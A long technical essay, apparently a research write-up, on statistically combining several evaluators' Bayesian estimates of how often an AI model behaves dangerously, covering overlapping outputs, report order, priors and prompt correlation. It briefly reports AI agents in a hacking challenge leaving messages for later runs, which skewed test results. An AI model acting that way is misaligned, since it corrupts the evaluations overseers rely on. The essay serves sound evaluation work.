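The proof treats each report as a random draw. Write hᵢ(qᵢ | φ) for the probability density of receiving report qᵢ if the overall parameter is φ. The theorem assumes that this density is mᵢ(φ) multiplied by a constant, which may differ between evaluators but not between values of φ. Let φ₀ be the best-fitting value, and compare it with some other value φ. Report i contributes the log-likelihood ratio

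ξᵢ = log[hᵢ(qᵢ | φ₀)/hᵢ(qᵢ | φ)],

which is positive when the report favours φ₀. The theorem has three main conditions:

1. The terms ξ₁, ξ₂, … are independent of one another.
2. Their variances v₁, v₂, … do not grow too fast. Specifically, the sum v₁/1² + v₂/2² + v₃/3² + … must be finite, as it is whenever all the variances stay below some fixed ceiling.
3. There is a unique best-fitting value φ₀. It has a prior probability above zero, and every other value fits each report worse on average.

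The log-odds of φ₀ against φ after K reports are the log of the prior odds plus ξ₁ + … + ξ_K. By the law of large numbers, the average of the ξ terms approaches the average of their expected values. Condition 3 makes each expected value positive, so the sum grows without limit and the probability of φ₀ approaches one. (The proof also needs the expected values not to dwindle towards zero. They might if each new evaluator made far fewer attempts than the last.)

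In the yes-or-no example, suppose the true share is 80%, evaluators can report only 80% or 20%, and the analyst is comparing a share of 80% with one of 50%. Each report of 80% adds 0.31 to the log-odds in favour of the true share, and each report of 20% subtracts 0.45. About 68% of reports will be 80%, so the average gain is 0.066 per report. After 100 independent reports, the total gain averages 6.6, which multiplies the odds by about 750.

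The proof uses independence when it applies the law of large numbers. Condition 2 limits how much each term varies, but only condition 1 ensures that the variations cancel out. If the reports share an error, the terms can all be off in the same direction, and adding evaluators may then concentrate the estimate on the wrong value or fail to concentrate it at all.

A second version of the theorem covers a continuous φ, such as an average rate. It replaces the single value φ₀ with a small region around it, and requires the possible values of φ to form a compact set (a range of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints). The normal model above lets μ be any number, so the analyst would have to put limits on μ and τ for the theorem to apply directly.

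The theorem is about the number of evaluators, but real evaluations have few. With nine evaluators, as for GPT-5, and τ = 0.5, the 95% interval for the typical odds would extend from about 28% below the estimate to 39% above it, however many attempts each evaluator made.

Adding more evaluators does not determine any one evaluator's own rate exactly. With an unlimited number of other evaluators, the analyst would know μ and τ, but C's log-odds would still have a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.50 from its own report and 0.40 after the revision with A and B. Only more attempts by C would reduce it further.

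### When a posterior can stand in for a likelihood

In a standard hierarchical model, evaluator i's contribution comes from its data. If Lᵢ(θᵢ) is the likelihood of those data, the factor is

∫ p(θᵢ | φ) Lᵢ(θᵢ) dθᵢ.

The posterior-as-data update uses qᵢ where this formula has Lᵢ. The two are proportional if evaluator i used a flat prior. Blomstedt and colleagues show that with flat priors and normally distributed estimates, their method is the same as standard random-effects meta-analysis. The example with A, B and C is therefore an ordinary random-effects calculation if the three evaluators used flat priors for the log-odds. As τ approaches zero, the evaluators' rates become equal, and the rule reduces to the multiplicative pool times the analyst's prior.

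Any other prior enters the result as if it were data, as in the uncorrected multiplicative pool. The prior must also be flat on the scale that the statistical model uses. A flat prior for the rate is not flat for the log-odds, where it has the same effect as one extra hit and one extra miss. This can matter a great deal when hits are rare. If the five evaluators with separate outputs and no hits share a common rate, a flat prior on the rate scale gives Beta(1, 1501), as before, with a mean of 0.07%. If the analyst converts the same reports to log-odds and uses a flat prior there, the extra hit and miss from each report stay in the product, which gives Beta(5, 1505), with a mean of 0.33%. The probability that the rate exceeds 0.5% rises from 0.05% to about 13%, so the AI model would fail the earlier test instead of passing it.

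The evaluators could not have avoided this by using a flat prior for the log-odds. With no hits, the data are consistent with arbitrarily negative log-odds, so that prior produces no valid posterior. They would have to publish their counts or let the analyst divide out their priors.

A more basic disagreement is about what a reported distribution means. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, consider someone who times a falling ball at 0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05. The uncertainty could describe a belief about the true time or how far the stopwatch's readings stray from it. These interpretations call for different calculations, and Munk and colleagues found in experiments that choosing the wrong one can change the answer greatly. They would update on a belief about the true value with Jeffrey's rule, which preserves the reported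 distribution, and would multiply the prior by the reported distribution only when it describes a likelihood. An evaluator's posterior is, on its face, a belief about the true rate, but the posterior-as-data update multiplies it in as a likelihood.

Blomstedt and colleagues see some benefit in keeping the priors, since a posterior may contain expert knowledge that is missing from the data. This is a good reason to keep them when each evaluator's prior reflects separate knowledge of its own setup, such as knowing that its prompts are unusually mild. If the priors are conventional choices, or all came from the same briefing by the developer, the analyst should remove them.

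### Computing the update

The integrals seldom have a neat solution outside the normal and yes-or-no examples. Evaluators with complicated models usually hold their posteriors as a large set of random draws rather than as a formula. Blomstedt and colleagues' procedure starts from those draws:

1. Fit a standard curve, such as a normal distribution, to each evaluator's draws.
2. Use the fitted curves in place of the real posteriors, and draw many joint samples of φ and all the θᵢ from the whole model. General-purpose software such as Stan can do this.
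3. Give each joint sample a weight. For each evaluator, divide the height of the real posterior at the sampled θᵢ by the height of the fitted curve there, then multiply these ratios together.
4. Draw again from the joint samples, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

The resampled values of φ approximate p*(φ), and the resampled values of each θᵢ approximate that evaluator's revised posterior, so one run gives both.

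Steps 3 and 4 correct for a poor fit, which is likely when there are few hits. On the log-odds scale, Beta(1, 301) has a long tail towards very low rates, and a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts the 95% upper bound at 1.5% instead of the correct 0.99%. With many evaluators or badly fitting curves, however, a few samples can receive nearly all the weight and largely determine the answer. The fitted curve must also cover every rate that the real posterior allows, because reweighting can't recover rates that step 2 never sampled.

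Hogg and colleagues' method needs no fitted curves, and it removes each evaluator's prior along the way. If evaluator i publishes S draws θᵢ₁, …, θᵢ_S and used the prior pᵢ(θ), the factor is approximately

mᵢ(φ) ≈ (1/S) × [p(θᵢ₁ | φ)/pᵢ(θᵢ₁) + … + p(θᵢ_S | φ)/pᵢ(θᵢ_S)].

Dividing a posterior by its prior leaves the likelihood, up to a constant. Astronomers still use this approach. *Evidence for a Peak at ∼0.3 in the Eccentricity Distribution* (2026) reuses existing posteriors for individual planets and keeps track of the prior used for each one. The method works well only if the original prior was broad enough for the posterior to have draws wherever the new model puts substantial probability.

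Having too few draws can seriously limit reweighting. *Population-informed priors in gravitational-wave astronomy* (2021) describes an attempt to reweight published posteriors for a full hierarchical model. The attempt failed because the public data contained only about 1,000 to 10,000 draws per event. Estimates of rare dangerous behaviour could have the same problem. Only about two of 1,000 draws from Beta(1, 301) would be above 2%, so an analyst would have to judge from those two whether the rate might be that high.

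### What evaluators need to publish

An evaluator whose results are simple counts should publish the hits and attempts for each prompt. The analyst can then fit a hierarchical model to the data instead of using a posterior in place of a likelihood. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents UK AISI's software for such models, which can also represent the nested structure of many evaluations, such as repeated attempts at tasks that belong to several groups. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on a test of AI agents, but that evaluators still seldom use them.

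Posteriors are more useful when the analyst can't repeat the original analysis. The prompts may be confidential, or the evaluator may have corrected for a judge's mistakes with a model that took weeks to build. Some methods routinely produce suitable posteriors. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), for example, gives each prompt its own Beta posterior and uses these to calculate the uncertainty in any overall score.

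For such a report to be usable, the evaluator needs to publish:

- the full posterior, either as a formula with its parameters or as a large set of draws with enough in the upper tail
- the scale of the posterior, such as rate or log-odds
- the prior, on the same scale, and whether it includes the developer's results or anyone else's
- the definition of θᵢ, covering the six features that determine which rate the evaluator measured

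A mean and a 95% interval are not enough unless the evaluator also names the type of distribution. If the report covers several rates, such as one for each kind of harm, each posterior draw should include a value for every rate, because separate summaries would not show how the rates are related.

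## What order-invariance shows when evaluators overlap

Order-invariance cannot show that a pooled estimate is right, because it holds however much the evaluators' tests overlap. Multiplying their posteriors gives the same product in any order. For example, if five evaluators each find no hits in 300 attempts, the product is Beta(1, 1501) in all 120 possible orders. That result is correct if they graded separate outputs, but wrong if they all graded the same 300.

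An analyst who shuffles the reports and gets the same result has therefore checked the calculation but learned nothing about independence. The test also doesn't help the analyst choose a formula, because the linear and geometric pools ignore order too when the analyst pools all the reports at once and each evaluator keeps its own weight. All three pools pass the test, yet they gave three different distributions for the two evaluators who saw 12 and 18 failures in 20 tasks.

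Blomstedt and colleagues derive their update from exchangeability, which doesn't rule out overlap either. Five evaluators who grade the same 300 outputs are exchangeable, since swapping their names changes nothing. With an unlimited supply of such evaluators, de Finetti's theorem would still provide a parameter given which their reports are independent. But that parameter would describe those outputs, for instance how many are hits, rather than the model's rate of dangerous behavior. Extra graders could settle how many of the 300 outputs are hits, but they would add no information about the next batch.

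Blomstedt and colleagues explicitly assume that the reported distributions are independent of the distribution the analyst is updating. When tests overlap, a second report on the same outputs violates this assumption.

### Correct updating on dependent results

Correct updating is order-invariant too, even when the results depend on each other. Write D₁ and D₂ for two evaluators' results. The rules of probability allow the analyst to split their joint probability in two ways:

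p(D₁, D₂ | θ) = p(D₁ | θ) × p(D₂ | D₁, θ) = p(D₂ | θ) × p(D₁ | D₂, θ).

The factor p(D₂ | D₁, θ) is the probability of the second result given both the rate and the first result. An analyst who uses p(D₂ | θ) instead leaves out anything the first result reveals about the second beyond what the rate does. The two factors are equal only when the results are conditionally independent given the rate.

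Suppose an institute grades 300 outputs and finds 3 hits, while a company grades 200 and finds 4. They have 100 outputs in common, which include 2 of the hits, and their judges make no mistakes. Starting from a flat prior, the correct updates are:

| Report taken first | Posterior after it | What the other report adds | Final posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | Beta(4, 298) | 2 hits in 100 new outputs | Beta(6, 396) |
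| Company | Beta(5, 197) | 1 hit in 200 new outputs | Beta(6, 396) |

Multiplying the two full posteriors gives Beta(8, 494), also in either order. The correct and incorrect calculations both pass the order test.

The amount each report adds does depend on the order. The company's report adds 200 outputs if it comes first and 100 if it comes second. Anyone stating how much the company's test added therefore has to say what evidence was already available.

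### Jeffrey's rule

Some methods of updating on uncertain reports give different answers depending on the order of the reports. The best known is Jeffrey's rule. Blomstedt and colleagues present order-invariance as an advantage of their method over Jeffrey's rule.

The rule applies when a report changes the analyst's probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive possibilities E₁, E₂, … but would tell the analyst nothing more if they knew which possibility was true. If the new probabilities are P*(E₁), P*(E₂), …, the new probability of any other claim A is

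P*(A) = P(A | E₁) × P*(E₁) + P(A | E₂) × P*(E₂) + …

*Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) gives numbers that can illustrate this. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model's rate of dangerous behavior exceeds a limit in English and in Korean. The analyst starts with a 30% probability that it does so in both languages, 10% in English only, 20% in Korean only and 40% in neither, so the totals are 40% for English and 50% for Korean. One evaluator then reports 80% for English, and another reports 60% for Korean.

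If the English report comes first, Jeffrey's rule doubles the two possibilities in which English exceeds the limit, from 30% and 10% to 60% and 20%. It shrinks the other two to about 7% and 13%. Because the languages are related, the probability for Korean rises to 67%. The Korean report then brings it down to 60%, which lowers the probability for English to 78%. The reverse order gives a different result:

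| Method | English exceeds the limit | Korean exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule, English report first | 78% | 60% |
| Jeffrey's rule, Korean report first | 80% | 74% |
| Multiplying, in either order | 76% | 72% |

In the last row, the analyst multiplies their current probability for a language by the evaluator's, rescales the result, then uses Jeffrey's rule to update the probability for the other language.

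Diaconis and Zabell (1982) point out in *Updating Subjective Probability* that, under Jeffrey's rule, a later report replaces an earlier one on the same question. If one evaluator gives a 20% probability that the rate exceeds 0.5% and another gives 5%, the analyst ends up with whichever number came last. Munk and colleagues suggest mixing the two reports and updating once, which amounts to the linear pool when the reports concern the same question.

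Diaconis and Zabell also prove that order makes no difference exactly when neither report would change the analyst's probabilities for the question the other report addresses. In their example, four suspects are equally likely to be a thief. One report then makes it 80% likely that the thief is left-handed, and another makes it 70% likely that the thief is a woman. One of the two left-handed suspects is a woman, and so is one of the other two, so learning about handedness leaves the probability that the thief is a woman at 50%. The probability that the left-handed woman is the thief ends up at 56% in either order.

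*Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) proves that Jeffrey's rule gives the same result however many copies of the same evidence it receives. If five evaluators grade the same 300 outputs and each reports Beta(1, 301), an analyst who adopts each report in turn stays at Beta(1, 301), which is correct. If each evaluator instead grades a different 300 outputs, for 1,500 in total, multiplying the reports is correct and Jeffrey's rule discards four fifths of the evidence. So a rule's order-invariance doesn't determine whether it counts the evidence correctly.

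### Is order-dependence a defect?

The most useful reply to the charge is still that of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who corresponded with Jeffrey in the late 1950s. Wagner recounts it in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*. A person's probability after an update reflects all their evidence so far, so updating to the same number need not represent the same new evidence when the updates happen in a different order.

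The Korean report shows why. It lowers the analyst's probability that the rate exceeds the limit from 67% to 60% when it comes second, but raises that probability from 50% to 60% when it comes first. The order therefore determines whether the report is evidence for or against a rate above the limit. Its Bayes factor, the new odds divided by the old odds, is 0.75 when it comes second and 1.5 when it comes first.

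Hartry Field showed in 1978 that updates commute (give the same result in either order) if each piece of evidence has the same Bayes factor whether it comes first or second. Wagner later proved the converse under mild conditions. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that Field's procedure is formally the same as multiplicative pooling.

Field tied each factor to a sensory stimulus, and Daniel Garber objected that repeating one stimulus would push belief towards certainty. An analyst who started at 50% and read the same report ten times, multiplying the odds by a factor of 1.5 each time, would reach 98%. Wagner answers that Field's mathematics works without the link to a stimulus. If the factor measures only what is new, a second reading of the report has a factor of 1, and so does a second accurate grading of the same outputs.

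*Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative* (Lange 2000) defends the rule differently. According to the summary in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (Cassell 2019), reversing the probabilities in a sequence of updates doesn't reverse the experiences behind them, so the two sequences that give different answers never contained the same experiences. Cassell replies that the rule either fails to commute its inputs or commutes the wrong ones, and that this defence leaves it with a worse kind of input than ordinary Bayesian updating has.

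Cassell's objection has a practical counterpart in pooling, since an evaluator's posterior may mix what it newly learned with the developer's earlier results.

Order should sometimes matter. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) suggests that Jeffrey's rule suits corrections, while a multiplying rule named after Judea Pearl suits improvements to existing beliefs. Suppose an evaluator discovers that its judge missed several hits, regrades the outputs and issues a new posterior. The new report should replace the old one, never the reverse.

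Pettigrew and Weisberg prove a result that might seem to favour multiplication. They consider someone who combines their own probability with each source's in turn, then uses Jeffrey's rule to adjust everything else. They also impose four conditions:

- if one opinion is 50%, the combined probability rises as the other rises
- two opinions of 50% combine to 50%
- small changes in an opinion don't cause sudden jumps
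- swapping the two opinions makes no difference

Under these conditions, only multiplicative pooling guarantees the same result in either order. An analyst who accepts them and insists on order-invariance must therefore use multiplicative pooling, which counts shared outputs once for every evaluator. Pettigrew and Weisberg don't recommend it for every case. Their theorem assumes that the combined probability depends only on the two opinions, and they acknowledge that the evidence behind an opinion could matter too.

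### Discounting whichever report comes second

An analyst who suspects that the tests overlap may give later reports less weight, but this makes the combined estimate depend on the order of the reports.

Suppose an institute finds no hits in 300 attempts and a company finds 6 hits in 300. The analyst starts from a flat prior, uses the full counts from whichever report comes first, and halves the counts from the other.

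| Report taken first | Counts used | Posterior | Mean rate | Probability that the rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute, 0 hits in 300 | 3 hits in 450 | Beta(4, 448) | 0.88% | 34% |
| Company, 6 hits in 300 | 6 hits in 450 | Beta(7, 445) | 1.55% | 83% |

A developer that wanted the lower estimate would only have to make sure that the institute reported first.

The analyst can remove this problem by attaching the discount to the evaluators themselves. If both reports get a weight of three quarters, the total is still 450 attempts and the mean is 1.2% in either order, though 1.2% may still be wrong.

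Suppose the evaluators shared half their outputs and their judges were accurate. The institute found no hits in its 300 outputs, so the 150 shared outputs contain none, and all six of the company's hits must be among the 150 outputs that only it graded. Together the evaluators saw 6 hits in 450 outputs, which gives a posterior mean of 1.55%. Halving the company's report wrongly removes three of those hits, and the even-handed discount removes one and a half. The analyst who took the company's report first, and so halved the institute's, got the right answer only because the institute's report contained no hits.

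### Tests that build on earlier tests

Order-invariance means that the order in which an analyst processes the reports doesn't change the combined estimate, but the order in which the tests take place might still change their results. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine a pundit who gives a serious opinion when consulted first but is so insulted at being consulted second that they adopt wild views. In AISI's hacking challenge, agents left messages for later runs, which had a similar effect. A developer might also change the safeguards between two evaluators' tests.

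More commonly, a later team reads an earlier team's results and chooses its prompts accordingly. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the later team's hit rate applies only to the prompts it chose.

Suppose one tenth of the prompts in the population of interest are framed as fiction. The first team makes 300 attempts, 30 of them on fiction prompts, and finds 6 hits, all on the fiction prompts. After reading this result, the second team makes all 300 of its attempts on new fiction prompts and finds 60 hits. Adding the counts gives 66 hits in 600 attempts, and a flat prior then gives a mean rate of 11%.

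The analyst should instead estimate separate rates for fiction, which had 66 hits in 330 attempts, and for everything else, which had no hits in 270. With a flat prior for each rate and weights of 10% for fiction and 90% for everything else, the mean overall rate is 2.3%.

If the second team had avoided fiction and found no hits in 300 other attempts, adding the counts would have given 1.2%, while combining the separate estimates would still have given 2.3%. Adding the counts therefore gives a result that depends on what the second team chose to test, even though the order of addition makes no difference.

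To model the second team's choice, write C for the prompts it chose. The likelihood is

p(D₁ | θ) × p(C | D₁, θ) × p(D₂ | C, D₁, θ),

where θ now stands for the rates on both kinds of prompt. If the team made its choice using only the first team's recorded results, the middle factor is the same for every θ and disappears when the analyst rescales. If the team first tried many prompts informally and kept the ones that worked, the choice itself carries information about θ, and the analyst can't use that information without a record of the trials. The later team should therefore record:

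- which earlier results it had seen, and when
- the prompts it could have chosen and how it selected among them
- every attempt, including informal trials and any it left out of the final count
- how it decided when to stop

A rule such as stopping at the tenth hit doesn't change the Bayesian calculation if the team reports every attempt and based its decision to stop only on those attempts. Leaving out unsuccessful attempts raises the apparent rate.

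The analyst could still start with the second team's report, since the two factorisations are equal, but following the order of the tests is much easier. Starting with the second report would require computing p(D₂ | θ) by averaging over every result the first team might have obtained and every choice of prompts that might have followed.

### Merging reports in pairs

Combining reports two at a time is harmless when all the evidence is separate. When the evidence overlaps, merging two reports can destroy information needed for the next merge, even if the formula is order-invariant.

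In an earlier example, three evaluators used 300 prompts each, and every pair had 100 in common. Suppose the same numbers describe graded outputs, with no hits. Two of the evaluators together graded 500 different outputs, so their correct combined posterior is Beta(1, 501). If all three share the same 100 outputs, the third evaluator adds 200 new ones, and the final posterior should be Beta(1, 701). If each pair shares a separate 100, the third adds only 100, and the final posterior should be Beta(1, 601). The analyst cannot tell from Beta(1, 501) which case applies.

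Tammet and colleagues measured this loss in a related problem. They considered three chains of reasoning for the same answer. Each chain holds only if all three of its items of evidence are valid, and each item has an 85% chance of being valid. Chain A shares one item with chain B, and B shares a different item with chain C, so there are seven distinct items. The task is to find the probability that at least one chain holds.

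| Method | Probability that at least one chain holds |
|---|---|
| All three chains together, with each item identified | 89.8% |
| Merge A and B, then merge the result with C as if it were a single chain sharing B's item | 83.2% |
| Merge A and B, then treat C as separate | 91.7% |

The merging formula is exact for two chains. It fails at the second step because the merged probability of A and B no longer shows how much of it depends on the item B shares with C. Treating that item as common to the whole merged result overcorrects, while ignoring it undercorrects.

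If an estimated degree of overlap replaces the list of shared items, the result depends on the merging order again. Tammet and colleagues describe a rule called cumulation, which uses such an estimate to interpolate between the results for full overlap and independence. Suppose three chains have chances of 30%, 50% and 80%, and the estimate is halfway between full overlap and independence. Merging the 30% and 50% chains first gives a final chance of 85.8%, while merging the 50% and 80% chains first gives 87.3%.

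Engineers face the same problem when networks of sensors exchange estimates of a moving object's position. A sensor may receive its own earlier measurement back from a neighbour as part of a combined estimate. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that exact merging requires explicit knowledge of what information the estimates share, and therefore a pedigree (a record of origin) for each new piece of information. *Event-Triggered Distributed Target Tracking via PRIMEX* (2026) calls this impractical for sensor networks with limited bandwidth. Bandwidth doesn't constrain a handful of evaluators, since a list of a few thousand output identifiers is a small file.

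An alternative in *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) is to restrict the sensor network to a tree, in which only one route connects any two sensors. Two sensors can then track the information they share by recording what has passed between them. Evaluators could similarly send their original reports to one analyst and not update on each other's pooled estimates, which would stop the same report from arriving by two routes. This wouldn't reveal outputs that two evaluators had both graded before they reported, because the sensor method assumes that the original measurements are conditionally independent. The analyst would still need each evaluator's list of outputs, and would have to keep the lists after merging the first two reports.

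## Correcting for shared outputs and prompts

An analyst with every evaluator's list of outputs can count each shared output only once. Shared prompts need a different correction, because a fresh output from a prompt another evaluator also used is only partly new evidence.

### Subtracting what both evaluators saw

Babic and colleagues call their approach the evidence-first method, because it combines what people observed rather than the probabilities they arrived at. Suppose two evaluators start from the same Beta(a₀, b₀) prior and report Beta(a₁, b₁) and Beta(a₂, b₂). If the outputs that both of them graded include s hits and t misses, the combined posterior is

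Beta(a₁ + a₂ − s − a₀, b₁ + b₂ − t − b₀).

Adding the parameters counts the shared outputs and the prior twice, and the subtraction removes one copy of each. If the evaluators share no outputs, s and t are zero, and the result is the multiplicative pool with the extra prior divided out.

Suppose evaluator A finds 6 hits in 200 outputs and evaluator B finds 8 in 200, both starting from a flat prior. Their posteriors are Beta(7, 195) and Beta(9, 193). They share 100 outputs, 4 of them hits. Multiplying the posteriors gives Beta(15, 387), as if the evaluators had seen 14 hits in 400 outputs. They saw 10 hits in 300 different outputs, and the formula gives the matching posterior, Beta(11, 291).

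The prior to subtract is the one the evaluators held before they had any evidence. Babic and colleagues describe two people who start from a flat prior and separately see eight draws each from similar urns. One ends up with Beta(7, 3) and the other with Beta(3, 7). They then watch the same four draws from a new urn, two of them white. The combined posterior is Beta(11, 11), which counts the four shared draws once and keeps all sixteen earlier ones. Likewise, an evaluator's own earlier tests should stay in the total, while results that both evaluators took from a developer's briefing belong in s and t.

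Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision-maker should combine the opinions of experts who share information. Babic and colleagues call his approach similar to theirs. They added a proof about the order of updating and combining, and showed that the combined estimate is close to a weighted average when the prior and the shared evidence are small compared with the total.

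As with the geometric pool, someone has to settle any disputed grades on the shared outputs before using the formula.

### How overlap moves the estimate

In the example, the correction mostly widens the posterior. The mean hardly changes, from 3.7% to 3.6%, because hits were about as common among the shared outputs as among the rest. With the same two reports and the same 100 shared outputs, but a different number of shared hits, the mean can move a long way:

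| Hits among the 100 shared outputs | Correct posterior | Mean rate | Probability that the rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(15, 287) | 5.0% | 46% |
| 2 | Beta(13, 289) | 4.3% | 26% |
| 4 | Beta(11, 291) | 3.6% | 11% |
| 6 | Beta(9, 293) | 3.0% | 3% |

Multiplying the posteriors gives Beta(15, 387) in all four cases, with a 10% probability that the rate exceeds 5%. This probability is far too low in the first case and too high in the last. So ignoring overlap can shift the estimate away from the right value as well as make it overconfident.

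Babic and colleagues derive the lowest and highest combined estimates for two people who report the same proportion p from samples of equal size. The combined estimate is p/(2 − p) if they share every hit and no misses, and 2p/(1 + p) if they share every miss and no hits. So when both evaluators report 4%, the correct answer could be as low as 2.0% or as high as 7.7%, although any average of the two reports is 4%.

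These extremes are unlikely if the evaluators came to share outputs for reasons unrelated to the grades. But evaluators may pass successful jailbreaks to one another and keep quiet about the failures, in which case most of the shared outputs will be hits. A developer might also screen out the hits before giving two evaluators the same batch, and then all the shared outputs will be misses. The record of overlap should therefore state how the outputs came to be shared. (A batch that someone has screened is also no longer a fair sample of the model's behaviour, and subtracting duplicates doesn't fix that.)

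### Updating before or after combining

Suppose A and B both grade the same 50 new outputs and find 2 hits. If the analyst updates the combined posterior with these results, it changes from Beta(11, 291) to Beta(13, 339). If the evaluators instead update their own posteriors before the analyst combines them, they report Beta(9, 243) and Beta(11, 241), and they now share 150 outputs with 6 hits. The formula then gives the same Beta(13, 339).

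Babic and colleagues prove that updating each evaluator's report before combining them always gives the same result as combining them first and then updating. Updating first adds the new hits and misses to both reports, so their sum counts them twice. Because the new outputs are shared, the formula subtracts one copy and leaves one, the same as updating the combined posterior would add.

The result is also Beta(13, 339) if only B grades the 50 outputs, because the sum then counts them once and the analyst subtracts nothing for them. The earlier theorem that no single formula can handle both public and private evidence still holds. The evidence-first method gets both cases right because it uses s and t as well as the posteriors.

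Despite the proof, an incomplete record of shared outputs can still make the estimate wrong. An analyst who overlooked the original 100 shared outputs but recorded the 50 new ones correctly would get Beta(17, 435) by either method, with 100 outputs counted twice.

### Dividing by the shared posterior

Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, reaches the same correction without using counts. Let q_c be the posterior that someone would hold after seeing only the evidence that both evaluators have. The combined posterior is then

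q(θ) ∝ q₁(θ) × q₂(θ)/q_c(θ),

provided that the rest of their evidence is conditionally independent. In the example, q_c is Beta(5, 97), the result of 4 hits in 100 outputs from a flat prior. Dividing by it removes the shared outputs and the extra prior together, and again gives Beta(11, 291).

The shared posterior can affect the combined probability as much as the individual reports do. In *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, Dietrich (2004) gives a table for yes-or-no questions that includes two people who both report 75%. If their shared information alone supports 50%, each has private evidence in favour of the claim, and the combined probability is 90%. If the shared information supports 75%, the combined probability is also 75%. If it supports 90%, the combined probability is only 50%, because each person's private evidence must have counted against the claim.

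With three or more evaluators, some evidence may be common to two of them but not to all. Dietrich handles this by merging step by step and dividing each time by what the two sides share. This resolves the earlier case of three evaluators who each graded 300 outputs without a hit, with 100 in common between every pair. Suppose each pair shares a separate 100:

1. Merge the first two reports. Beta(1, 301) × Beta(1, 301)/Beta(1, 101) gives Beta(1, 501).
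2. Work out what the third evaluator shares with either of them. It shares 100 outputs with each, and all three have only the flat prior in common, so Beta(1, 101) × Beta(1, 101)/Beta(1, 1) gives Beta(1, 201).
3. Merge the third report. Beta(1, 501) × Beta(1, 301)/Beta(1, 201) gives Beta(1, 601).

If all three share the same 100 outputs, the second step divides by Beta(1, 101) instead and gives Beta(1, 101), so the final posterior is Beta(1, 701).

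Five evaluators can form 26 groups of two or more, and each group might share evidence that nobody else has. When the evidence consists of graded outputs, combining all the lists and deleting the duplicates is much easier. Dietrich's method is more useful when evaluators can't release their evidence, or when it doesn't reduce to counts. Each group could then publish a posterior based on the evidence its members share, without publishing the evidence.

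### Fresh outputs from the same prompts

Suppose several evaluators use the same prompts and together collect m fresh outputs from each prompt. There are no duplicates to delete, but outputs from the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

Each prompt has its own chance of producing a hit. If the evaluators drew the prompts at random from a population with an average chance of θ, a single output has variance v = θ(1 − θ). Outputs from different prompts are independent. For two outputs from the same prompt, their covariance equals the variance of the chances across prompts, because a prompt with a high chance of a hit makes both more likely to be hits. Dividing this covariance by v gives their correlation, r.

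The number of hits on one prompt is a sum of m outputs, so its variance contains m terms of v and m(m − 1) terms of rv:

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)r].

With independent outputs, the variance would be mv. The real variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys and notes that a confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect.

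If five evaluators each run the same 300 prompts once, and r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. Their 1,500 attempts are equivalent to 1,500/3 = 500 independent ones, and the interval is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be with 1,500 separate prompts. Repeating the prompts more would add little, since even unlimited outputs from these 300 prompts would be equivalent to only 300/0.5 = 600 independent attempts.

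With a fixed number of runs, it is therefore better to test more prompts than to repeat each prompt more times. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 runs in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance between repeated runs of one task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

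The correction assumes that the decision-maker cares about a wider population of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this assumption explicit by treating an evaluation's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. If a regulator only wanted to know how the model behaves on those 300 prompts, every new output would add information and no correction for reusing prompts would be needed. Shared prompts also help when comparing two models, because differences in difficulty between the prompts largely cancel out.

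Evaluators can have this problem even if no two of their prompts are identical. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that test authors often build prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the design effect is 3.4, so the test's effective sample size is about 29% of its nominal size. If several evaluators use the same templates, m should include all their outputs from each template.

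### Estimating the correlation

With enough hits, an analyst can estimate r by comparing the variation in hit rate between prompts with the variation expected from chance alone. Published values of r vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. Mustahsan and colleagues ran each task in two tests of AI agents up to 64 times and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. The lowest came from GPT-4o on the hardest tasks, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time.

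That last result suggests that r could be low when hits are rare, but it is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. A model's safeguards might block nearly every prompt but fail reliably on a few, which would make r high even though hits are rare.

The value of r also depends on the model's settings. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which implies an r of one third. If the randomness in the model's output is turned off, it gives the same answer to a question every time, so r rises to 1 and repeating the questions adds no information.

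Known differences between kinds of prompt can inflate the estimated correlation between outputs from the same prompt. If fiction prompts produce many hits and other prompts produce none, the correlation will look high even if prompts within each kind are equally likely to produce hits. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) deals with a similar problem in repeated grading by calculating the design effect separately for correct and incorrect answers. In *Who Gets Named*, the design effect for one comparison was 3.83 when calculated within each group and 5.35 across both.

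### When nobody finds a hit

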